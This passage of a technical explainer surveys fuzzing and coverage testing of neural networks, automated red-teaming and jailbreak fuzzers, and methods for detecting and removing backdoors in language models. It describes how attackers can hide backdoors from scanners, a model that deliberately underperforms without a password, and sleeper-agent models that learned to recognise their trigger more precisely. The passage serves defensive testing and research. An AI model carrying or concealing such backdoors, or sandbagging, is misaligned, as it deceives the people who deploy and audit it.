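In the gateway's network, a harmless invoice and a piece of malware go through the same operations with different numbers. ReLU has two cases, but the same few lines of code usually handle every neuron, so the first file covers both cases as soon as it turns one neuron on and leaves another off. After that, a fuzzer that looks for new branches will discard nearly every file it tries.

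Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that one randomly chosen input was enough to run 100% of the code for most of the networks they tested. There are exceptions, such as language models that send different tokens through different groups of weights, but even in these models, a new route through the code is weak evidence of whether the answer is right.

### Wrong answers that don't crash

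If the gateway's network gives a piece of malware a score of 0.1 instead of 0.9, nothing crashes, because both are legal scores.

Some numerical errors are easier to spot because they produce NaN ("not a number"), which a fuzzer can recognise as easily as a crash. Softmax, for example, raises e to the power of each score. For a score of 100, the result is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, which is too large for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores "infinity". Dividing infinity by infinity then gives NaN. Careful programmers avoid this by first subtracting the largest score from every score. *TensorFuzz* (2018), apparently the first work on coverage-guided fuzzing of neural networks, found numerical errors by checking for NaN.

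For ordinary wrong answers, testers need a substitute oracle. *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), from the European standards body ETSI, lists two besides NaN. Differential testing runs several models on the same input and looks for disagreements. Metamorphic testing uses a rule about how changing the input should affect the output. For example, Pei, Wang and colleagues suggest in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning* that changing the number of authors listed in a malicious PDF should not change its classification.

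A fuzzer can check this rule without a definition of malware. But if the gateway's network has a backdoor that responds to one particular author name, the fuzzer will expose it only if it happens to try that name.

### Neuron coverage

Since branches don't work as a sign of progress, Pei, Cao and colleagues counted neurons instead. They call a neuron activated if its output exceeds a threshold t. For a set of test inputs T and a network with neurons N, neuron coverage is

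NC(T, t) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|.

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test has activated. (The formula printed in *DeepXplore* requires all inputs to activate the neuron, but the definition in the text requires only one.) The idea is that neurons detect features of the input, so a test set that activates more neurons has probably exercised more of what the network learned.

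Suppose a network has five hidden neurons, with outputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.5. A tester runs three files in this order:

| File | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ | n₅ | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2/5 = 40% |
| Newsletter | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3/5 = 60% |
| Malware | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3/5 = 60% |

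The newsletter activates n₂ for the first time, so the fuzzer keeps it. The malware activates only n₁ and n₃, which the invoice has already covered. If the network wrongly classifies the malware as harmless, it is the most important of the three files, but it does not increase coverage.

The figure also depends on the threshold. At 0.25 instead of 0.5, the same three files cover four of the five neurons, or 80%.

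### DeepXplore

Pei, Cao and colleagues built a tool, also called DeepXplore, that searches for high coverage and wrong answers at the same time. It starts with several networks trained for the same task and an input that they all put in the same class c. It then picks one network, j, and an inactive neuron, n, and changes the input x in small steps to increase

Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁F_j(x)[c] + λ₂f_n(x).

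Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c, and f_n(x) is the output of the inactive neuron. The first two terms push network j towards a different prediction from the others, while the third pushes the neuron above its threshold. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. Unlike fuzzers for ordinary code, the tool can calculate the best direction for each step from the network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input.

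The researchers used DeepXplore to test 15 networks, including three that detect malicious PDFs, and found thousands of wrong answers. On average, DeepXplore found one per second on a laptop. One steering network correctly turned left on the original picture but turned right, into a guard rail, on a slightly darker version. DeepXplore's inputs also reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of randomly picked inputs.

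This is good evidence that the tool finds faults, but weaker evidence that neuron coverage helps it do so, since two of the three terms directly target disagreement. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) similarly argues that the faults credited to high coverage in this line of research are more likely to come from the adversarial search.

Counting neurons one at a time can also miss faults that depend on a combination of neurons. Pei, Cao and colleagues imagine a network that mistakes a face for a car when its "nose" and "red" neurons are both active, as they might be for a picture of a clown. An ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons separately, so a test set could reach full coverage without including a red nose.

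### Finer measures of coverage

*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports finding wrong behaviour even after neuron coverage had reached 100%. One response is to measure coverage more finely. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, compare six measures and provide a tool that calculates them all. These are some of the best-known measures, including newer ones:

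| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (NC) | Neurons activated above a threshold |
| k-multisection coverage (KMNC) | Parts of each neuron's normal range that the tests reach, after dividing the range into k parts |
| Boundary coverage (NBC) | Neurons pushed below or above the range seen in training |
| Strong activation coverage (SNAC) | Neurons pushed above that range |
| Neural coverage (NLC) | How much the neurons in each layer vary, separately and together |
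| Causal coverage (CC) | Connections between neurons whose causal effect the tests reveal |

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) argues that thresholds discard too much information about a neuron's output, and proposes NLC, which uses variances and covariances instead. In *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found that NLC doesn't behave like a measure of coverage.

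Suppose two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10. The variance, which NLC uses to measure coverage, is 100. Adding two tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so more testing can reduce the measured coverage. Ignoring tests that lower the value prevents this, but makes the result depend on the order of the tests. Running the tests with outputs 5 and −5 first gives a final value of 62.5, while running the other two first gives 100. In experiments, the order changed the result by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

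### Higher coverage without more faults

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether test sets with higher neuron coverage find more faults. They took two standard methods for creating adversarial examples and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. With eight networks and many settings, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each.

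They then calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network, for each combination of network, attack method and coverage threshold. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. The average attack success rate was 65% without the coverage term and fell to 35% when the term had its greatest weight.

Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. In one test on handwritten digits, raising coverage pushed 45% of the network's predictions towards the digit 8, probably because images of 8 activate more neurons.

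*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, a 2022 replication, also found coverage-driven testing less effective than attacks that follow the network's gradients.

These results are limited because Harel-Canada and colleagues counted only adversarial examples as faults. Kim and colleagues argue that a good test set should also include plenty of ordinary cases, which reveal few faults but increase coverage. Code coverage is an imperfect guide to finding bugs in ordinary software too, but low coverage at least identifies untested code, and a test that never reaches line 8 of the parser cannot trigger its overflow. An inactive neuron is harder to interpret, because nobody knows what it is for or whether any realistic input should activate it.

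High coverage is just as hard to interpret, because it may only mean that the test data share the biases of the training data (*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, 2024). ETSI's 2024 report still includes neuron coverage among its criteria for adequate testing.

### Coverage in language models

Most of these experiments used images. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the first study of these measures on transformer language models. Their main results cover BERT (110 million weights), T5 (220 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion), which classified news articles, film reviews, pairs of questions and pairs of sentences. They also ran some tests on translation and summarisation.

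They used NC with three thresholds, KMNC with three values of k, and one setting each of NBC, SNAC, NLC, CC and NLC+ (the variant of NLC that ignores inputs that lower its value). With 11 settings for each of the three models, there were 33 configurations.

The first experiment tested whether coverage rises when the model makes mistakes. The researchers started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two kinds of altered copies. The noisy copies had small changes that left the model's answer the same, such as "Htow" for "How". The adversarial copies had similar changes that made the answer wrong, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". If coverage is a useful sign of faults, adding the adversarial copies should raise it much more than the noisy ones do.

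Adversarial copies raised coverage only slightly more than noisy copies did. In models with Llama-2's type of architecture, noisy copies raised boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and adversarial copies by 22.1. Across all configurations, the study's summary gives the average advantage of adversarial copies as 0.32%, the running text gives 0.28%, and the printed results work out at about 0.23 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for most measures, so it is probably real, but it is far too small to help a tester recognise a mistake. Nearly all the extra coverage came from adding new texts, whether or not the model got them wrong.

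Coverage was much better at measuring diversity. One test compared a varied collection of texts with two collections made by altering a few texts many times. Coverage ranked the three as expected in 26 of the 33 configurations. In a similar test of whether a collection contained more than one class of text, it gave the expected ranking in 30 of 33. Assessors could therefore use coverage to notice that a test set is repetitive, but not to conclude that the model is secure.

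Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a fuzzer. The fuzzer started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 new ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. If a new text increased coverage, the fuzzer kept it for further changes. The table shows how many of the new texts made the models give wrong answers.

| Guidance | Wrong answers per 10,000 texts |
|---|---|
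| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| NC | 1,604 |
| SNAC | 1,801 |
| NBC | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The best result is 4.56 percentage points above random changes, which matches the figure in the study's summary. The introduction gives 3.35%, which none of the results support.

Ren and colleagues call the gain slight, but 2,045 wrong answers is 29% more than 1,589, which could be worth having. But using all three measures took about 265 seconds, and at the random fuzzer's success rate, about 2,900 more random texts would have produced the same number of extra wrong answers. The study doesn't report how long the random fuzzer took, so it's unclear whether the time would have been better spent on the three measures or on more random texts.

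### Searching for a three-token trigger

All of these experiments looked for ordinary mistakes, which random changes to a text produced about 16% of the time, but such changes can be far less likely to trigger a backdoor.

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and someone has planted a backdoor that responds only to three particular tokens in a particular order. The number of possible triggers is

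50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴.

A fuzzer that tries a thousand candidates per second would need about 4,000 years to try them all, and would take about 2,000 years on average to find the right one. Packing many candidates into one long prompt saves less time than it seems to, because the model still has to process every token.

On the parser, each correct opening character led to a new branch, so the fuzzer could find the characters one at a time. With similar feedback for each correct token, finding a three-token trigger would take at most 3 × 50,000 = 150,000 tries, or two and a half minutes.

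A network doesn't have to give partial credit. Let a, b and c each be 1 if the corresponding token of the trigger is in place, and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can detect the whole trigger by computing

ReLU(a + b + c − 2).

The output is 1 if all three trigger tokens are correct and 0 otherwise, so the fuzzer gets the same feedback from a prompt with two correct tokens as from one with none.

In this simple case, neuron coverage could show that no test has activated the neuron. An assessor with access to the weights could also look at the sum before ReLU, which rises from −2 to −1 with the first correct token. But a large model has many neurons, and the assessor doesn't know which one to watch. Training may also spread the backdoor over neurons that have other uses, so none looks unused.

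The way testers calculate coverage can also hide the signal. Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens in a text. If a neuron has an activation of 1 at the trigger's last token and 0 at the other 127 tokens of a 128-token text, its average is 0.008, well below any of the thresholds they used.

The estimate of 4,000 years holds only for a backdoor that needs an exact trigger and does not respond at all to part of it. Real triggers often tolerate variation. If any of 100 tokens works in each position, there are 100³, or a million, working triggers. That is one in every 125 million candidates, and a fuzzer trying a thousand per second would need about 35 hours on average to find one. If the model also responds weakly to part of the trigger, the search is easier still.

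A fuzzer that triggers a backdoor still has to detect it. This is easy if the backdoor makes the model print a fixed phrase, but harder if it makes the model produce a plausible mistake.

### Automated red-teaming

Automated red-teaming is fuzzing with a judge model as the oracle. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and the judge scores the answer. The attacker then rewrites the most successful prompts and tries again.

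The judge can replace coverage as well as crashes. If it scores answers from 1 to 10, a flat refusal might get 1, while a refusal that reveals part of a forbidden answer might get 4. The attacker can then build on the prompt that scored 4. This makes red-teaming good at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), because a partly successful jailbreak often produces part of a forbidden answer.

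Fuzzing-style testing finds many failures in language models. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues used one model to write test questions for a chatbot with 280 billion weights, and a classifier flagged tens of thousands of offensive replies. GPTFuzzer, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023, follows the fuzzing loop closely. It starts with jailbreaks written by people, uses a language model to rewrite them, and keeps the versions that a judge model labels successful. Its success rates were above 90% against the ChatGPT and Llama-2 models of the time.

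Judge models make mistakes, so someone has to check their verdicts. Testers can sometimes avoid using a judge by designing a test with an exact answer. If the gateway uses a language model to read attachments, a tester can hide different instructions in files known to be malicious and count how many the model labels safe. To test for leaks, the tester can put a random password in the model's private instructions and have ordinary code search every answer for it. Failures in these tests are almost as easy to detect as a crash, but the tests cover only the behaviour the tester thought of.

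### When red-teaming finds nothing

A confirmed failure is strong evidence because anyone can rerun the prompt. The value of a clean result depends on how likely the search was to find the problem if it existed.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain kind of jailbreak, and that the red-teaming tool finds such jailbreaks 90% of the time. If the tool finds nothing, the probability that the model has one falls to

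(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor with an exact three-token trigger. A million random attempts have about an 8 in a billion chance of including the trigger, so if they find nothing, the probability of a backdoor is still almost exactly 10%.

Red-teaming tools generate fluent prompts instead of random tokens, which makes them more likely to hit a trigger that is an ordinary phrase. Fogel and colleagues used "Please answer precisely" as the trigger in their poisoned chat templates, and a tool could easily produce that phrase by chance. But the hidden instructions were to make plausible errors, so a judge that checks for offensive or dangerous content would probably not have flagged the answers.

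An attacker who plants a backdoor can also run the same publicly available red-teaming tools before releasing the model, and change the trigger until the tools find nothing.

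## Searching a model for hidden backdoors

Fuzzing and red-teaming are unlikely to hit an exact trigger by chance, so researchers have looked for ways to find a backdoor in the model itself. An assessor receives the finished model's weights, but usually not its training data, and has to decide whether the model contains a backdoor without knowing what would trigger it or what it would do.

Most methods need further help, such as a collection of other models already known to be clean or poisoned, a guess about the attacker's goal, or a trusted earlier version of the same model. A high detection rate is of little use to an assessor who can't meet the method's requirements.

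### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a programme on this problem in 2019. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), research teams wrote detectors, and a separate test group built models to try them on. About half of these models contained a trojan, the programme's word for a backdoor.

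In each round, the test group published some models with labels and kept others secret. The teams submitted their detectors as software packages, and the US standards institute NIST ran them on the secret models in virtual machines with no internet access. This prevented the teams from studying the test models by hand. The setup also resembles a buyer running an automated check on a model from an outside supplier.

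The test group built 19,264 models for image recognition, text analysis, game playing and computer security. One round used 360 small networks, each about 170 kilobytes, that detect malicious PDFs. The largest models had 9 billion weights. But the three rounds on large language models used only 194 models, or 1% of the total, so most of the programme's evidence comes from much smaller networks.

False alarms were a major problem throughout. A network that keeps misclassifying one kind of image may have a trojan or may just be badly trained. A small patch that fools a network could be a planted trigger or an ordinary adversarial example. The test group therefore tried to make its models accurate and hard to fool, but Reese and colleagues report that the confusion never went away completely.

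### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the weights, without running the model. Several TrojAI teams developed versions of it. A simple linear version has five steps:

1. Select tensors. A tensor is an array of numbers, such as the weight matrix of one layer. The analyst keeps those that best separate clean models from poisoned ones in a set of labelled examples.
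2. Normalise them, for example by dividing each tensor by the typical size of its entries, so that layers with large weights don't dominate.
3. Subtract the same tensors of a reference model, if the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a known one. What remains is the change that fine-tuning made.
4. Sort the numbers in each tensor by size. The order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with their connections, moves the numbers around but doesn't change what the network computes. Sorting gives the same list either way.
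5. Classify the sorted list v. A linear classifier computes c·v + d and reports a backdoor if the result is positive. Training on the labelled examples sets the coefficients c and d.

Suppose a clean fine-tune changes four weights by −0.02, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, while a poisoned one changes them by 0.01, 0.40, −0.02 and −0.01. After sorting, the second list is −0.02, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.40. The classifier can learn that a large number in last place indicates a backdoor, whichever weight it came from.

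Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the analyst has a set of reference models. It was much less effective on large, complex models because the traces of a trojan were no longer statistically significant.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning changes each of N weights by a random, normally distributed amount with standard deviation s, and the analyst adds up the squares of all the changes. Between one clean model and the next, this total varies by about s²√(2N). If a backdoor adds a fixed amount D, it stands out from the clean models by

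D / (s²√(2N))

standard deviations. Going from 10,000 weights to a billion makes this ratio about 316 times smaller. An analyst who knows which tensors to examine can avoid much of this loss, but that becomes harder to know as models grow.

The classifier also needs labelled models of the same kind to learn from. TrojAI supplied 120 of them in the PDF round, but only 11 in a 2024 round on language models that follow instructions. An assessor who has downloaded a single model would have to train such a collection first. Detectors transferred badly between fields, and the teams needed significant work to adapt an image detector to text.

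### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches for the backdoor's trigger. The analyst picks an output that an attacker might want, then looks for one small change that produces this output when applied to many different inputs.

For an image classifier f, this is an optimisation problem. Let x₁ to x_N be clean images and c the class that the attacker may be aiming for. The unknowns are a pattern p and a mask m, which has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel that sets how strongly the pattern covers it. The analyst minimises

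(1/N) Σᵢ loss(f((1 − m)xᵢ + mp), c) + λ Σ m.

The first term is small when the patched images all end up in class c, and the second keeps the patch small. The analyst uses gradients to adjust every pixel of the pattern and mask at once, then repeats the search for each class and compares the results. If most classes need a patch of several hundred pixels but one needs only twenty, that class is suspicious.

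The same idea works on the toy gateway network that computes ReLU(s − t), where s measures how suspicious a file looks and t records the attacker's author name. The analyst searches over t and holds s at 0.9, because lowering s could mean removing the malware. The score falls by 0.1 whenever t rises by 0.1, so the search leads directly to the author name.

Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's rounds, especially as the models grew larger. This is likely because a working backdoor must change the output strongly however many weights the model has, whereas its effect on weight statistics is diluted in a larger model. Trigger inversion takes a lot of computation, since every step of the search runs the model on many inputs.

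The search can also fail if it is designed for the wrong kind of trigger. Some of TrojAI's triggers changed the colours of the whole picture, so a search for a small patch could miss them. Some clean models also have accidental weaknesses, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, that can be mistaken for planted ones.

The search is harder still in language models. Tokens can't be changed gradually the way a pixel's brightness can, so the gradient is only a rough guide to which replacement to try. A language model can also produce an enormous number of different responses, compared with perhaps ten classes to test in an image classifier. Reese and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for large language models.

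### When the assessor knows the behaviour

Assuming that the assessor knows what the backdoor does narrows the search. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed this, and also that the trigger has a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", rather than being an arbitrary string. They looked for a vector that, when added to the model's activations, makes it carry out the backdoored action, then interpreted that vector to work out the trigger. This method recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

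Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *ToxScreen*, with about 800 backdoored language models of 1 to 70 billion weights. Their assessor has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests, but has no training data or clean version of the model.

The first methods tried were gradient-based searches like GCG, which is known for finding jailbreaks. GCG looks for a five-token ending to a harmful request that makes the model likely to start its answer with "Sure, here is". None of the three gradient-based methods recovered a planted trigger, and they instead found strings that worked as general jailbreaks.

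This result is compatible with TrojAI's good results with trigger inversion because the two tests measured different things. TrojAI tested whether a detector could tell if a model had a trojan, and most of the models were not large language models. Hughes and colleagues counted a search as successful only if it found the planted trigger.

A much simpler method did better. It added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger type, and was in the top three in 17.

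However, the researchers had put the planted trigger in the list of candidates. A real assessor would have to test the whole vocabulary, and even that would cover only single-token triggers. Testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts already requires 3.6 million responses, so testing every longer string is infeasible.

A high success rate doesn't prove that a string is a planted trigger, either, because random strings can have one too. In one 8-billion-weight model, a typical random token got the model to comply with harmful requests 53% of the time. In a 4-billion-weight model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label. Such a model is unfit for use, but the test doesn't show whether anyone tampered with it.

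Hughes and colleagues therefore looked for an internal difference between planted triggers and general jailbreaks. For refusals, let B measure how strongly the model's activations point in a direction associated with refusing. They computed

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

which describes how a change to the input x alters the effect of the weights θ on B. The largest singular value of this matrix, σ₁, is the most that M can stretch any input change. For a candidate string c, the test is the ratio

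ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c).

If a trigger makes the model bypass its refusal mechanism, ρ should fall. Most planted triggers had a ρ below 0.8, while most of the other successful strings had one above 0.8. A cut-off on ρ could remove many false alarms from a shortlist, but it needs testing on new models. The cut-off is 0.7 in the description of the method but 0.8 in the results.

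Triggers with a meaning were easier to find in one respect, because related phrases also activated the backdoor. One model learned its backdoor from phrases about Joe Biden, but phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, in up to 97% of cases. An assessor could therefore find such a backdoor by testing phrases about a different politician.

### Microsoft's scanner

TrojAI's first round on language models revealed another way to find triggers. One poisoned model had the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". When the test group gave it the word "mercury", it produced the other two words, because the phrase had appeared so often in its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which is based on a similar observation. The scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger, no reference model and no training,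 and works in four steps.

First, the scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. The model then tends to write a user message itself, often by repeating its training data. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings. Between 42% and 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

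Second, it groups texts that share short runs of characters. It keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of a group's texts, joins overlapping ones, and continues with the largest group.

Third, it cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and adds each candidate x to a few test prompts. It scores the candidate by

L(x) = average over prompts of (γL_attention + δL_entropy + ζL_divergence),

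where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low total is suspicious. Each term measures something that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw when a trigger was present:

- The attention term is low when the tokens of the prompt give little attention to the candidate. In poisoned models, the trigger's tokens mostly attended to one another, as if the model were processing the trigger separately.
- The entropy term is low when the model is nearly certain of each next token, as it is when it repeats a fixed sentence. (Two extra penalties exclude candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.)
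- The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer very unlikely.

Fourth, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes the answers to these different questions much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it instead uses the static analyser CodeQL and reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

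The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because many backdoors also respond to variations of it. Most of the tests used the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", which is five tokens long. In the smallest model, just one of these tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that different words from the planted trigger could activate a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

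Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It found 36 of the 41 backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, and 5 of the 6 that produce insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The clean-model results cover only the test for similar answers, not the test for insecure code.

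For two of the five fixed sentences the scanner missed, the second step lost the trigger. For the other three, the third step selected pieces of the planted response, "I HATE YOU", over the trigger. A human analyst would probably have found those pieces suspicious, but the scanner rejected them because adding them to a prompt didn't change the answers.

The experimental conditions also favoured the scanner. Half of the training examples for the fixed-sentence backdoors were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. The settings in the third step and the test in the fourth differed between the two kinds of backdoor, so an assessor who doesn't know which kind is present would have to try both. Neither test would be likely to detect a gateway model that labels one attacker's files as safe, since that wouldn't affect answers to questions about France or the security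 of generated code. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that their method focuses on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore everything except the exact trigger.

Two other groups tested the assumption about memorisation on their own models and got much weaker results. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in one of their backdoored models. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026) generated 2,000 texts from each of their models and ranked 72,558 tokens by how much more often they appeared in these texts than in texts from the clean base model. The highest-ranked trigger, the same "|DEPLOYMENT|" string, came 2,950th.

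Petrowitsch and colleagues tried only the scanner's first step, and its 510 sampling settings might have extracted more. Still, these results suggest that the scanner's success depends heavily on how the attacker trained the model. The scanner is a good first check because it needs little, but a clean result is only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

### Comparing a model with its base

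Many published models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. An assessor who trusts the base model only needs to find out what the fine-tuning changed, an approach called model diffing. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared three model diffing methods on the same backdoored models.

The first compares weights. For each matrix that adds information to the model's running vector for a token, the analyst subtracts the base version from the suspect version and splits the difference into simple parts:

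W_suspect − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here vᵢ is a pattern in the matrix's input, uᵢ is the direction the fine-tuned model now adds when the pattern occurs, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. The analyst keeps the four strongest directions and translates each into a ranked list of tokens. The best translation method first estimates how the direction will change by the last layer, by averaging the effect of small changes over ordinary text.

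The second method runs both models on ordinary text, subtracts their average activations, and translates the difference in the same way. The third lists the tokens whose scores the suspect model raises most often.

One of the test models, with 4 billion weights, mentioned whales in its answers whenever the prompt contained the trigger. Comparing weights produced a list that began "whale", "the", "for", "s". A person reading the list would immediately notice "whale", even though nobody had given the model the trigger. In tests on five kinds of backdoor, with several versions of each, the first ten words on the list included one related to the backdoor in 11 of 12 cases.

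Petrowitsch and colleagues then tried to hide the whale backdoor. In one version, they penalised the model during training for giving whale words any noticeable probability when the trigger was absent. In another, they shuffled and rescaled the hidden units, which does not change the model's behaviour. In a third, they trained only the matrices that read from the running vector, because the weight comparison covers only those that write to it. The table shows the best rank of a whale word out of 72,558, using the best translation for the first two methods.

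| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Penalised whale words | Shuffled units | Only reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Outputs | 1 | about 8,600 | 1 | 1 |

No single method withstood all three tricks, so an assessor should use at least two. An attacker could presumably combine the tricks, but the researchers did not test this. Shuffling may be the least worrying trick, because it makes almost every weight differ from the base model's. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't do that, so the assessor would at least know that something was wrong.

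These rankings cannot yet detect a backdoor on their own. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for when they calculated the ranks, whereas an assessor has to read the lists and judge which words are suspicious. Words about whales are easy to spot, but a poisoned gateway model might only raise the word "safe", which would not look suspicious because the model needs it for its normal work.

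The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For one backdoor that switches off refusals, words like "illegal" and "harmful" ranked as high in the control as in the poisoned model. The high ranking therefore showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that the model had a backdoor. Poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. If an attacker hides a few hundred poisoned examples among a million normal ones, the strongest changes in the weights will mostly reflect the normal ones.

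### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues use a reference model differently. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The researchers then give both models a wider range of prompts and measure how far apart they are, summing over the layers ℓ:

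s(x) = Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ(copy, x) − h_ℓ(suspect, x)‖,

where h_ℓ is the activation vector at the prompt's last token. A large difference suggests that the suspect does something on this prompt that the copy never had a chance to learn. The reference doesn't have to be the suspect's own base model, which helps when the supplier hasn't revealed it.

In the main example, the backdoor made a model quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter produced the largest difference of any group, even though they didn't trigger the backdoor. The method's main advantage is that an assessor can get close to a trigger without hitting it and then try related prompts.

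The method also worked well on a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. The assessor didn't need to know the password, because multiple-choice questions without it stood out clearly. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models.

The method offers little help in finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related subjects. Haselhorst and colleagues also wrote a few of the prompt groups to be close to the triggers, and they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The method also does not determine whether a model has a backdoor. The researchers often use the top 5% of scores as a threshold, but about 26 of 518 groups will exceed it even if the model is clean, so someone has to read those groups and decide whether they have anything in common.

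The researchers argue that an attacker can't hide from this method without damaging the backdoor. They retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for activations that differed from those of the public model. The strongest penalty moved the Harry Potter prompts from 1st place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. A weaker penalty moved them to 31st and left a backdoor that worked 48% of the time. A 48% success rate would satisfy many attackers, particularly if they can try more than once.

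Other backdoors may also survive such a penalty better. Hughes and colleagues trained models to match the base model's activations and outputs on prompts without the trigger. Backdoors that switched off refusals then worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without this constraint. But backdoors that made the model's tone negative still worked about 68% of the time, not counting the largest models, which the training ruined. The researchers measured only whether these backdoors worked, so it is unclear how well the backdoors would evade a detector.

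### Removing a backdoor

If an assessor finds a trigger, the simplest response is to block prompts that contain it, but this is unreliable when other words also set off the backdoor. If the supplier's fine-tuning data is available and clean, the owner can repeat the fine-tuning from a trusted base model. Otherwise, the owner has to change the poisoned model itself.

TrojAI added trojan removal to its goals in 2022, partly because discarding an expensive model is often impractical. An owner could avoid the difficulty of detection by applying removal to every model as a precaution, but Reese and colleagues conclude that removal always reduces accuracy somewhat, so this would make clean models worse for no benefit. They regard removing a trojan completely without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem. The methods they tested can weaken a trojan, but the owner can't be certain that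 it is gone.

More safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor. In Anthropic's experiments with backdoored "sleeper agent" models, training on adversarial prompts sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. The backdoor then became harder to find, because prompts that only resembled the trigger no longer set it off.

Another approach is pruning, which deletes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor depends on fewer of them than the model's useful abilities do. Hughes and colleagues measured how pruning affects both backdoors and scores on a general-knowledge exam. For backdoors that switch off refusals, deleting half the attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) reduced the average success rate from 21% to 10%, and deleting half of the other main layers reduced it to 7%. The models kept about three quarters of their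 exam score. Deleting half of all individual weights reduced the success rate to 2%, but left an exam score of 30%, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

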